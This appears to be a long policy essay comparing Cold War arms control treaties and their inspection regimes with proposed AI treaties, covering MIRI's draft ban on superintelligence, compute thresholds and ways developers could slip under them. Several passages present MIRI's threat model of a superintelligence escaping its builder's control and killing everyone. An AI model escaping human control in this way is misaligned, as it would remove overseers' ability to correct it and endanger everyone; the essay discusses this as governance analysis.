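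The INF Treaty was worth having because the weapons it left in place were poorer substitutes for those it banned. A Tomahawk flies at about 880 km an hour, so it would need two hours to travel the 1,800 km that a Pershing II covered in about ten minutes. That made it much less suited to the sudden strike on command posts that Soviet leaders had feared. The treaty only partly reduced this threat, because a Trident II fired from close to the Soviet coast could arrive almost as quickly as a Pershing II and was accurate enough to destroy a missile silo.

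The weapons a treaty still allows can also improve until the ban has little effect. Russia Matters points out that air- and sea-launched cruise missiles can now deliver nuclear warheads to much of the part of Europe that the INF Treaty was supposed to protect. In October 2015, Russian ships in the Caspian Sea fired cruise missiles at targets in Syria about 1,500 km away, a range at which the treaty banned ground-launched missiles.

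### Whether great powers ban weapons they cannot replace

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, argue that the INF pattern is close to a rule. They find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. In their account, a small state can forgo a weapon because a great power may protect it. A great power has no such protector and has never been willing to rely on a coalition of weaker states, so it gives up only weapons it can replace. It also dislikes letting inspectors near its military secrets.

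If they are right, a treaty that capped American and Chinese AI would be something new. They therefore think the most feasible arrangement for AI is one like the NPT, which does not cap the leading powers, but they doubt it would be enough if those powers kept taking risks to get ahead of each other.

The 1963 test ban is a good check on the claim, partly because the paper's appendix, described as a full list of arms control treaties since the mid-nineteenth century, omits it. The treaty restricted how the superpowers developed their most important weapon, but it left underground tests legal because the two sides could not agree on inspections to detect them. The United States then carried out about 700 more tests, roughly twice as many as before the treaty, and the Soviet Union carried out about 500. Those underground tests produced the warheads for the multiple-warhead missiles of the 1970s.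 The test ban fits the claim very well because underground testing was a substitute for testing in the open air, and both countries used it heavily.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that states accepted the ban because germs could infect the attacker's own side and nuclear weapons did the same job better. They quote British analysts who saw in biological weapons a "negligible additional deterrent effect next to the megaton bomb". A substitute can make a ban easier to accept, which explains why states signed, but it does not ensure that they comply. The Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear warheads and still secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing.

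The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, also signed in 1972, limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two missile-defence sites each, and later to one. Emery-Xu and colleagues say that the defences of the time would not have changed the strategic balance, and that the United States withdrew once the technology began to look viable. They describe the treaty as a limit on deployment, but for 30 years Article V also forbade both great powers to develop or test defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. Both had a substitute for these defences, though, because a country that cannot shoot down incoming missiles can still deter an attack by threatening to retaliate.

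The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is the hardest case for Emery-Xu and colleagues' argument. It bans a weapon that armies had used on a large scale, binds great and small powers alike, and allows intrusive inspections, which the chemical industry helped to design. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents and finished destroying them in 2017. The United States declared about 28,000 tonnes and finished in 2023. Emery-Xu and colleagues list the convention in a chart as a precedent for international verification, but they write in the text that history offers no precedent for verified limits that constrain major powers. The convention's inspections seem to contradict that claim. The convention supports their argument about substitutes, because troops could protect themselves from gas with masks and suits, and Russia and the United States had conventional and nuclear weapons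 that their generals valued more.

Before the nuclear age, the Washington Naval Treaty limited battleships, and navies turned to large cruisers, which the treaty restricted in size but not in number.

The claim survives these tests, but partly because "powerful" and "substitute" are loosely defined. A defender can call almost any banned weapon weak, or find another weapon that does a similar job. Since the 1960s, every great power that has signed an arms treaty has also had nuclear weapons as a last resort, so every lesser weapon has had a substitute of sorts. The record most firmly supports the narrower finding that no great power has given up its nuclear weapons. This is less discouraging for AI, because the United States and China would still have their nuclear weapons after limiting their AI.

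### What a "class" would be in AI

The INF negotiators could define their class of weapon by where a missile was launched from and how far it flew. AI models are harder to classify because the same model may write software, translate contracts and look for weaknesses in a rival's computer network. A treaty could still ban a particular use, a particular skill, or systems above some level of ability, but each ban would leave a different substitute available.

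The most ambitious proposal is to ban superintelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, has long argued that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Two of its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, made that case in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's website includes a model treaty, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a report by MIRI's governance researchers, develops the idea further. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), drew on principles from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention for a moratorium on dangerous AI.

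MIRI's draft defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Testing a system against that definition would be unsafe, and nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. The draft therefore bans the steps that lead towards superintelligence. It limits compute to somewhat below what leading models had already used by 2025 and prohibits research that would make AI more capable or more efficient.

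According to its annotations, the draft goes well beyond the nuclear treaties. Article I of the NPT only forbids nuclear states to help others get the bomb. The draft would also oblige each party to assist, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to stop a superintelligence project anywhere, because a single success could be fatal. The annotations draw on the INF Treaty mainly for verification methods, such as monitoring factories that had once made the banned missiles.

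The annotations' example of a ban on a weapon not yet in use is the 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons. It bans the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind people permanently, but it does not ban testing them, a limit noted in the annotations. Armies also had easy substitutes for the banned weapon, because they could still use lasers to find ranges and guide bombs, and could still use guns against people.

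MIRI's draft treaty would ban superintelligence but let people keep using present AI models as a substitute, and its governing council could approve exceptions for such things as self-driving vehicles and medical technology. The INF Treaty let both countries improve their substitutes for the missiles it banned, and the Trident II submarine missile was a considerable improvement. Improving a submarine missile doesn't turn it into a banned ground-launched missile like the Pershing II, but a general-purpose AI that keeps improving eventually becomes the thing MIRI's draft bans. The draft's parties would therefore have to accept a substitute that stays roughly as good as it is now for as long as the ban lasts, which Scher and colleagues say could be decades.

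Nuclear weapons might be an adequate substitute for superintelligence in deterring invasion. They deter it today, and would probably continue to do so if every country obeyed the ban on superintelligence. The deterrent might fail if one country cheated and its superintelligence could track submarines or disable command systems. Nuclear weapons also would not provide the economic growth and medical discoveries that governments hope to get from more capable AI.

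A much smaller class is AI that decides whether to use nuclear weapons. According to the White House, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over that decision when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. The substitute for such AI is a human commander, which both countries already had. The United States had promised in 2022 to keep a human involved. Neither country had to give up using AI to watch for missile launches, sort intelligence or suggest targets.

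The promise has some value because a state can have a reason to automate the decision to launch. In 1985, while Pershing IIs stood in West Germany, the Soviet Union put into service Perimeter, a system for sending launch orders if an attack had killed the country's leaders. Its designers kept a few officers in a protected bunker to make the final decision. A government that feared a sudden strike on its capital might want to remove those officers. It could instead choose a safer option, such as missile submarines, which would survive a first attack and give its leaders time to think. But the Lima statement included no means of verification, and a president who always accepted a computer's recommendation would technically comply.

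The remaining candidate is a ban on specific dangerous capabilities, such as designing pathogens or breaking into computer networks. Governments would give up more for some capabilities than for others. Most states have already renounced biological weapons, so law-abiding governments would give up little by accepting a rule against models that help to make them. Their scientists could keep using AI for vaccines, as long as developers could separate the helpful knowledge from the harmful.

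Dangerous AI software is difficult to separate from useful software. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug company, used AI to search for toxic molecules. The company's software normally predicted toxicity so that chemists could avoid it, but the researchers told it to look for toxicity instead. Within hours it had produced 40,000 candidates, including known poisons such as the nerve agent VX. A ban on software that can find poisons would also ban the software that screens them out of medicines.

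Hacking is even harder to give up. Intelligence agencies use it every day, defenders need the same skill to find flaws before attackers do, and human hackers are a slow and expensive substitute for thousands of AI agents. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that cyber weapons depend on secrecy for almost all their usefulness. A country could let inspectors count its missiles without losing them, but if it disclosed its list of software flaws, its rivals could repair every one. Governments are more likely to agree to spare certain targets, such as hospitals or nuclear command systems, than to give up hacking altogether.

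### A weapon that would destroy its builder

MIRI's reply to the argument about substitutes is that if superintelligence would escape its builder's control and kill everyone, nobody would lose anything by giving it up or need a replacement for it. The draft's annotations call the race "lose-lose" and the incentive to cheat illusory. A country could own nuclear weapons for decades without being harmed by them, but MIRI thinks building a superintelligence would itself be the disaster.

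The reply is sound for a government that shares MIRI's estimate of the danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government values a superintelligence it controls at +100, one a rival controls at −100, and one nobody controls at −900, and that any builder runs the same risk of losing control. The table shows the government's expected result.

| Chance that the builder loses control | It builds and its rival does not | Neither builds | Its rival builds and it does not |
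|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | +80 | 0 | −116 |
| 20 percent | −100 | 0 | −260 |

A government that puts the risk at 20 percent should be glad to sign a ban, even without a substitute. On these numbers, so should any government that puts the risk above 10 percent. But the government at 20 percent would still rather build than let its rival build (−100 versus −260), so it would need convincing evidence that the rival had stopped.

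Several heads of AI companies seem to be in this position. Scher and colleagues cite Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance that things go catastrophically wrong, and Elon Musk's suggestion that he joined the race because it would happen with or without him.

A government that puts the risk at 2 percent expects to keep control, so it sees a ban as giving up the most valuable technology in the world and getting present-day AI in return. MIRI could reasonably answer that the loss should be far larger than 900 because extinction is permanent, and with a large enough loss even a 2 percent risk would be too much. But governments have lived for decades with some chance of nuclear annihilation because they thought they could keep it small, and they may well treat superintelligence the same way.

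Scher and colleagues concede that, as of mid-2025, neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt. They also write that an aligned superintelligence, one that does what its owner wants, might give that owner unrivalled economic, military or technological power. They mean this as a warning about tyranny, but a government confident that its engineers could align such a system might see it as a reason to build one quickly.

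Such confidence can be badly mistaken. Emery-Xu and colleagues recall that Harry Truman insisted the Soviet Union would "never" build a bomb, although Robert Oppenheimer had told him it soon would. An accident may or may not correct a similar mistake about AI. After the attack on Hugging Face, Amodei wanted the industry to slow down but kept building. An official who expects to keep control can regard the same incident as a fault in one company's testing that it can fix before the next model.

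MIRI's proposal makes one concession to this official. The ban would end once researchers had shown for years that they could solve alignment problems and governments had dealt with misuse, so a country could in principle have its superintelligence later. That may appeal to a country that is behind. The leader, however, would also lose its lead by waiting, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among their plan's drawbacks. Emery-Xu and colleagues think verified limits are easiest to agree before any country has pulled far ahead, whereas McGuire advises lengthening the lead first.

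### A shared project as the substitute

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider an international monopoly, which would offer a confident government a stake in a common superintelligence project in return for giving up its own. One international body would control the most advanced AI, and its members would share the benefits. Inspection would be simpler than under a cap. No country would have the concentrated computing power to train the most advanced models alone, so inspectors would not have to work out whether each country's data centres were training a permitted model or a forbidden one.

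The Acheson–Lilienthal report of 1946, which Oppenheimer helped write, concluded that inspection alone could never make rival atomic programmes safe. It proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run the dangerous plants itself. That June, the United States offered the United Nations a version of this plan under which it would keep its own bombs until the authority was working. The Soviet Union, which was building its own bomb, refused.

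Emery-Xu and colleagues see some reasons why AI might go better. Few companies make the chips, and a well-funded common project might get so far ahead that no country would think competing worthwhile. They suggest putting the project's data centres somewhere vulnerable, so that any major power could destroy them if another seized control. But they admit that a state or group of states might take over the project and shut the others out, and that poorer countries would hesitate to trust it. The leading country would also have to give up its lead, much as it would under a cap. They conclude that it is too soon to say which of a monopoly, verified limits or an NPT for AI is the most feasible.

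## What a treaty can count: missiles, fissile material and computing power

Governments would have to agree on what to count whether they wanted a cap on AI, a joint project or an NPT for AI. Nobody can measure danger directly, so the INF negotiators limited missiles by range, the IAEA's inspectors measure plutonium and uranium, and most proposals for AI limit compute. A treaty that relies on such a proxy works only while the proxy roughly tracks the danger. Missile range and kilograms of fissile material have tracked it for decades, but the compute needed for a given AI capability falls every year.

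### Missiles by type, plutonium by the kilogram

Two governments will argue endlessly about which missiles are fit for a surprise attack, but they can usually agree on how far a missile has flown. The INF Treaty, whose text the Reagan Library (1987) publishes, relies on rules such as these:

- The range of a new ballistic missile is the greatest distance to which its owner has tested it. The range of a new cruise missile is the distance it can fly before its fuel runs out.
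- If one missile of a type falls within the banned range, every missile of that type does.
- A launcher that has held or fired a banned missile counts as a launcher for that missile.
- If the owner stores a ballistic missile in pieces, its longest stage counts as a whole missile.

These rules are more likely to count too much than too little. A government could not keep a banned missile by taking it apart or by promising to use it only at short range. The treaty also named eight existing types, so nobody had to prove the disputed range of the SS-23.

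The rule on tested range still left a gap. Russia flew its RS-26 missile about 5,800 km in 2012, which put it just outside the ban, and then tested it at around 2,000 km. A dispute over tests of a different Russian missile later led to the treaty's collapse.

For the NPT, the IAEA uses a unit called the significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material for which it cannot rule out the possibility of making a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The agency also estimates how long a well-prepared state would need to turn each material into metal bomb parts. Its long-standing goals for how quickly to detect a diversion are roughly based on those estimates.

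| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The numbers are compromises. A state that took plutonium metal the day after a monthly inspection could shape it into bomb parts well before the next one. The Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium, and the US Department of Energy has acknowledged that 4 kg can be enough. Weighing is also imprecise. Japan designed its reprocessing plant at Rokkasho to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, and a 1 percent measurement error on that amount would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

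But the physics behind these numbers hardly changes. According to public figures, decades of better bomb design have cut the plutonium needed for a bomb by about a third. The IAEA has therefore been able to keep the same significant quantities since the 1970s, and its inspections are still useful.

### Telling military from civil use

Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, applies to AI two properties that political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe use to explain why some technologies are easier to control than others. Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civil ones. Integration is how widely and deeply armed forces and the civil economy have adopted it. A technology is hardest to monitor when its military and civil uses look alike, so inspectors have to look more closely, and it is also highly integrated, so a closer look exposes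 more secrets unrelated to the treaty.

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) uses missiles and biotechnology to illustrate the contrast. Missile silos are large, stay in one place and are hard to mistake for anything else. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the factory around it may be full of trade secrets.

Missiles were once hard to tell apart from civil rockets. When the United States proposed a freeze on missiles in 1964, Soviet missiles and space rockets shared boosters and launch pads, so the United States wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos while the larger space rockets still stood on open pads, so SALT I could rely on satellites for verification. Civil and military nuclear technology are still hard to tell apart, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb. But few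 other industries use such plants, so a government that admits inspectors reveals little about the rest of its economy or its army.

The table places three parts of AI on the same two scales.

| Technology | Can outsiders tell military from civil use? | How widely is it in use? |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles | Easily, since about 1970 | Strategic forces and space launch |
| Plants that can make bomb fuel | With difficulty | Mostly nuclear power |
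| Biotechnology | With difficulty | Medicine, food and farming |
| AI chips | No, though a large cluster is easy to find | Large data centres of every kind |
| Large training runs | No, though their size leaves traces | A few developers, who supply everyone else |
| Finished models | Hardly at all | Most of the economy, and more and more of the military |

Hickey, who works at OpenAI, gives examples of how easily civilian AI can be put to military or intelligence use. Chips reserved for climate modelling can run simulations for military planners, and a model that answers customers' questions can analyse intelligence. He still thinks compute is a more promising basis for distinctions than data or algorithms. Daley puts large chip clusters somewhere between missiles and biotechnology, because they are easy to see but one cluster may serve researchers, paying customers and an intelligence agency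 in the same week.

An agreement that banned only military AI would therefore be extremely hard to check. A cap on compute avoids part of the problem because it applies to every large training run, whatever its purpose. Similarly, the INF Treaty banned conventional missiles along with nuclear ones, so inspectors did not have to establish what was inside a warhead. But a compute cap this broad also stops harmless activity, such as training a large model for medical research. It does not solve the problem of integration either, since an inspector who measures one run may learn about everything else in the building.

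### The thresholds in law and in the MIRI draft

Belfield points out that a rule based on what a model can do may take effect too late, because someone may have stolen the model or done harm with it before its developer discovers its abilities. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, and a compute threshold exempts the many small developers who fall below it.

In 2024 Belfield described 10²⁶ FLOP as the emerging standard. In October 2023 President Biden had ordered developers to report training runs above that size, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union and California have since put thresholds into effect. MIRI's draft treaty, on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, proposes much lower ones.

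| Rule | Training compute | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | The law presumes "systemic risk"; the developer must notify the European Commission, test the model and report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ FLOP, including later fine-tuning | The developer must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents |
| MIRI draft | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The state must report the run in advance, and an international agency may monitor or pause it |
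| MIRI draft | Above 10²⁴ FLOP, or above 10²³ for further training of an existing model | Ban |

Neither law limits how large a model anyone may train. MIRI's ban would start at 10²⁴ FLOP, which is a hundredth of California's threshold and below the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that DeepSeek used to train V3. MIRI counts between 50 and 100 models that had passed that threshold by mid-2025.

The draft also requires monitoring of any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. If 16 H100s did useful work 40 percent of the time, they would take 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and five years to reach 10²⁴. The owner of an unmonitored cluster could therefore break the ban only very slowly, at least with 2025 algorithms.

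Even a count of operations needs careful definition. Chips can do more operations per second with less precise numbers, and a developer might claim that these operations should count for less. MIRI's draft rules this out by using the raw total or its equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher.

### When the algorithms improve

MIRI's draft rates an H100 at 990 trillion operations a second, or about 10¹⁵. At 40 percent use, one chip performs this much computing in 100 days:

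0.4 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 100 × 86,400 ≈ 3.4 × 10²¹ FLOP

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would then occupy about 29,200 chips for 100 days. The table shows what a developer would need to match the original model in 100 days if better algorithms each year cut the compute needed for the same capability to a third or a sixth of the previous year's level.

| Years later | Threefold progress a year | Sixfold progress a year |
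|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ FLOP, 29,200 chips | 10²⁶ FLOP, 29,200 chips |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 9,700 chips | 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 4,900 chips |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 3,200 chips | 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 800 chips |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 1,100 chips | 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP, 140 chips |

After one year the model would be well below California's threshold, and by the third year it would be below the EU's at either rate of progress. With sixfold progress, even MIRI's draft would allow it in the third year, if the state reported the run and the agency did not object. Newer chips shrink the cluster further. Nvidia's B200 does more than twice as many operations a second as the H100, so the first row would need only about 13,000 B200s.

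The best-known estimate of the actual rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI. They analysed more than 200 test results for language models released between 2012 and 2023, and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold improvement a year. Their 95 percent confidence interval is 5 to 14 months, or about 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. Dario Amodei guessed in January 2025 that the rate was about fourfold, up from the 1.68-fold his team had estimated in 2020. The sixfold column is therefore somewhat above the published range, but these estimates predate 2026, and AI systems that help with AI research could raise the rate.

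Two well-known models provide a rough check. By Belfield's figure, GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months later and did better than the original GPT-4 on most standard tests, with less than a sixth of the compute. At that rate, the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of about three each year, although some of the gain may have come from better training data.

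Ho's estimates imply a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested the main innovations on small models and surveyed the literature on others, but could account for less than 100-fold. Much of the rest seems to come from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over older designs grows with the size of the training run. If they are right, algorithms have improved much more slowly for small models than for large ones, and a treaty that kept models small would also slow the algorithmic progress that undermines it. This effect would be stronger under MIRI's low cap than under a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, which leaves developers plenty of room to find improvements that work best at scale.

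### Capability that a training count misses

Developers can also make a finished model more capable without training it further. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and letting it work for longer often improves its answers. Charlie Snell and colleagues found in 2024 that on problems a small model could sometimes solve, extra computing at the time of use let it beat a model 14 times larger. Daley notes that this method can also add new capabilities. A training threshold also does not account for how many copies of a model are running. A limit on chips would still have some effect, because thousands of copies that each reason at length need many chips.

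Computing power is harder to count when training is spread across several sites. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights on a trillion word fragments, using up to 14 machines on three continents. By the usual formula this took 6 × 10²² FLOP, enough to require a report under MIRI's draft. Each machine held eight H100s, half the number at which the draft's monitoring begins. The draft's definition of a cluster would still cover the machines, because it includes chips that are networked to work together, but an inspector would first have to find out that the machines were networked.

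Distributed training is still harder to hide at larger scales. A cheat trying to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days would need about 290 H100s, which would fit into 19 unmonitored sites. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP in the same time would take more than 1,800 such sites, which would be much harder to equip, connect and hide. Distributed training therefore threatens a low threshold more than a high one, but slow algorithmic progress in small models is a reason to set the threshold low.

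A developer can also train a model on the answers of a better one, a method called distillation. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that it used about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with its R1 reasoning model, to train several smaller models. One of these, with 32 billion weights, scored 73 percent on a difficult American mathematics competition. When DeepSeek trained the same base model by trial and error, without R1's answers, it scored 47 percent. If each example ran to 5,000 word fragments and DeepSeek went through the set twice, distilling this model took about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. MIRI's draft would not require anyone to report a run that small.

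The EU tries to deal with this in its AI Act by counting the compute used to generate synthetic training data. But a developer that collects answers from a competitor's model may not know how much compute produced them.

Distillation mostly helps followers catch up, because it requires a stronger model that somebody else has already trained. A threshold could therefore still slow the leading developers. It would be much less useful in an AI version of the NPT, which would aim to keep other countries from acquiring what the leaders have.

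### A threshold that can be revised

Defenders of compute thresholds usually describe them as a warning sign that governments can adjust as the technology changes. Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance but could still carry them out. He thinks compute is a suitable measure for now, because a large run needs chips, power and coordination and leaves evidence before the model is finished, but he does not expect it to remain one. An imperfect measure would do less damage under this agreement than under a ban. If a run escaped notice, a government would get less warning, whereas MIRI believes that a single violation of its ban could kill everyone.

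Supporters of thresholds disagree about whether to raise or lower them over time. Belfield expects the threshold to rise, so that it continues to cover only a few of the largest models. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, wants a threshold to keep covering high-risk development even as better algorithms reduce the compute it requires, which means lowering the threshold. The choice depends on what the treaty is for. Two rivals that want to avoid being surprised by each other's best models need a threshold that rises as those models use more compute, while a treaty meant to keep everyone from building a model that can design a pathogen needs one that falls as algorithms improve.

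Revising a number is fairly easy in domestic law. The European Commission can change the EU threshold without passing a new act, and California's technology department must recommend updates to its definitions every year from 2027. Treaties are slower to change. Both countries had to ratify any amendment to the INF Treaty. An amendment to the NPT needs a majority of all parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the IAEA's board, and the parties have never adopted one. The significant quantities can be revised without an amendment because they are not in the NPT's text.

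The Chemical Weapons Convention has a simpler procedure for updating its lists of chemicals, but even that takes time. After a Novichok nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, its members added the Novichok family to the list of the most tightly controlled chemicals. The change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. If the compute needed for a given AI capability fell threefold each year, it would fall about twelvefold in 27 months. If it fell sixfold each year, it would fall more than fiftyfold over the same period.

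MIRI's draft would let the head of its international agency change the thresholds immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless a majority of a 15-member council approved it. The United States and China would each have one vote and no veto, so other countries could lower the limit on American or Chinese training runs even if both governments objected. MIRI concedes in its annotations that world leaders may hesitate to delegate so much power.

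The agency would also need to know how fast algorithms were improving. MIRI wants it to test the models that states report, which would give it some idea of the trend. But a company that discovers a much more efficient method has commercial reasons to keep it secret, and a government planning to cheat has even stronger reasons. Daley expects opponents of an agreement to cite every possible evasion as proof that nobody can verify it, and a secret improvement in algorithms would be particularly hard to rule out.

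A falling threshold would eventually reach hardware too common to monitor. If algorithms became three times more efficient each year, then in about seven years 16 H100s running for 100 days could match a 10²⁶ FLOP training run today. With sixfold annual gains, they could do so in a little more than four years. MIRI would therefore also restrict research on better algorithms, but inspectors would then have to look for violations in papers, code and private conversations.

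## Inspection: what it shows and what it gives away

A limit on missiles, plutonium or computing power relies on each government to declare what it has, and its rivals have little reason to trust that declaration. The INF Treaty let inspectors check declarations on a larger scale than any earlier agreement between the superpowers had. It also carefully limited what the inspectors could see.

### How the INF inspections worked

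The two governments exchanged lists, then carried out five kinds of inspection. According to Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the official history of the American inspection agency, the United States declared 2,332 items at 31 sites and the Soviet Union declared 5,439 at 130. The items included missiles, as well as 289 American and 825 Soviet launchers. The lists also gave each site's coordinates and boundary, and the size and weight of each type of missile.

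| Inspection | What the inspectors did | When |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Counted the declared items at each site | July and August 1988 |
| Elimination | Watched the owner destroy them | 1988 to 1991 |
| Closeout | Confirmed that a base no longer had banned missiles | After the owner declared it closed |
| Short-notice | Returned to a listed base, open or closed | Up to 20 a year for three years, 15 for the next five, 10 for the last five |
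| Gate monitoring | Checked what left one factory | Continuously, for up to 13 years |

Sixteen hours before its first inspection team landed in Moscow on 1 July 1988, the United States told the Soviet Union when the team would arrive and who was on it, but not which site it would inspect. The team waited in Moscow for at least four hours before its leader, Lieutenant Colonel Lawrence Kelley, named the SS-20 base at Rechitsa in Byelorussia. Soviet escorts then had nine hours to get the team there. After a briefing from the base commander, the inspectors could search for up to 24 hours. The treaty gave them the right to look inside only buildings, vehicles and containers big enough to hold the smallest banned item. They finished in about eight hours, and both sides signed a short factual report in English and Russian.

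By 29 August American teams had made 114 baseline inspections covering 129 sites, and Soviet teams had made 31. Together they recorded 7,681 items, close to the 7,771 that the two governments had declared. Each country had also sent a team to measure samples of the other's missiles, so that later inspectors would recognise a banned one.

American inspectors watched every scheduled Soviet elimination, from the first at Kapustin Yar in July 1988 to the last SS-20 in May 1991. The short-notice quotas allowed each side 185 further visits over 13 years. According to Harahan, the two sides could make more than 340 inspections in the first year alone. American planners expected to need up to 400 people and over $120 million a year.

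### The factory gates at Votkinsk and Magna

Base inspections could not show which missiles the Votkinsk plant was making. The plant had assembled the SS-20 and still assembled the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters and railway wagons. The main difference was that the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, and the SS-25's second stage was 20 cm longer. Satellite photographs of the train could not show which missile was inside, so the Soviet Union could have kept making SS-20s and shipping them as SS-25s.

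The treaty therefore let up to 30 Americans live beside the plant and watch its exits day and night. They could not enter the plant, but they patrolled its 4.7 km perimeter and measured any wagon large enough to hold a banned missile. They could also install an X-ray scanner to check the length and width of the missile inside a canister, and eight times a year they could have a canister opened.

Eight looks a year could catch a violation large enough to matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the plant shipped 60 missiles a year. If one was an SS-20, eight random looks would have only a 13 percent chance of finding it. If ten were, the chance of finding at least one would be 79 percent. The scanner would raise both chances because the Americans could use it on every missile.

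The United States accepted Soviet inspectors at a factory in Magna, Utah, where Hercules, a private company, had made motors for the Pershing II missile. The inspectors watched the 400 to 500 vehicles that left each week and could stop and measure any big enough to carry the missile's first stage. The factory was still making other rocket motors, so Hercules had to work with Soviet officers at its gate.

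Even with this agreement in place, the scanner was still not in use after a year. Soviet officials had yet to approve its technical documents and operating procedures, and Soviet engineers had to finish the building for it. Harahan calls its installation and early operation controversial. Although both governments had already agreed what the machine was for, the gate monitoring still took long negotiations over equipment that had to reveal a missile's length and little else.

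### Inspectors and satellites

In January 1988, as the Senate prepared to consider the INF Treaty, Halsted, a former official of the American arms-control agency, argued in *To Catch a Treaty Cheater* that on-site inspection was "oversold". Halsted pointed out that earlier treaties had relied on national technical means, meaning a state's own satellites and other remote sensors, and thought the Soviet Union had complied with those treaties quite well.

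His main objection was to short-notice inspections. A satellite image or an intercepted message would usually prompt one. If the inspectors then found nothing, Washington could conclude either that the Soviet Union was complying or that it had hidden the evidence. Americans would trust a clean result mostly when they already believed the Soviets were honest. Gerard Smith, who negotiated the 1972 treaty on missile defences, had testified that he would choose satellites over inspectors for that treaty because of such ambiguities.

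Halsted also thought the Soviet Union had almost no reason to cheat, since it could openly build SS-25s that would reach every target of an SS-20. He was probably right about the motive, but the SS-25 was also the best available place to hide an SS-20. Gate monitoring gave evidence about what was inside the SS-25's canister, which satellites, Halsted's preferred method, could not see.

The inspectors also missed things, because they could visit only the places on the agreed lists. In March 1990 East Germany announced that it had 24 of the banned SS-23 missiles. Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria turned out to have some too. Moscow said it had handed them over before the treaty and so had not needed to declare them. American teams had inspected sites in East Germany and Czechoslovakia without finding them. Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, who ran the American inspection agency, had said in 1988 that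 the treaty did not provide an "anytime/anywhere regime". His inspectors could confirm what was at a particular site, and he thought this gave his government more confidence and perhaps made relations more predictable.

### The IAEA's accounts and what lay outside them

A state without nuclear weapons that has joined the NPT reports its nuclear material to the IAEA, and each plant keeps accounts. Inspectors check these by weighing and sampling the material, sealing containers and reviewing camera footage. They then work out how much is missing:

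Missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg, ships 30 kg and ends with 108 kg, then 2 kg is missing, and the inspectors have to decide whether measurement error could explain it. The agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities, or two to three per facility, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*

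Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors visited Iraq's nuclear centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year and found the declared material in place. Iraq was meanwhile trying to enrich undeclared uranium with large electromagnets, partly in buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors did not visit. The IAEA discovered the extent of this work only after Iraq had lost the war and the Security Council had given inspectors far wider powers. In June 1991, inspectors near Fallujah photographed trucks hauling the magnets away while Iraqi soldiers fired over the inspectors' heads.

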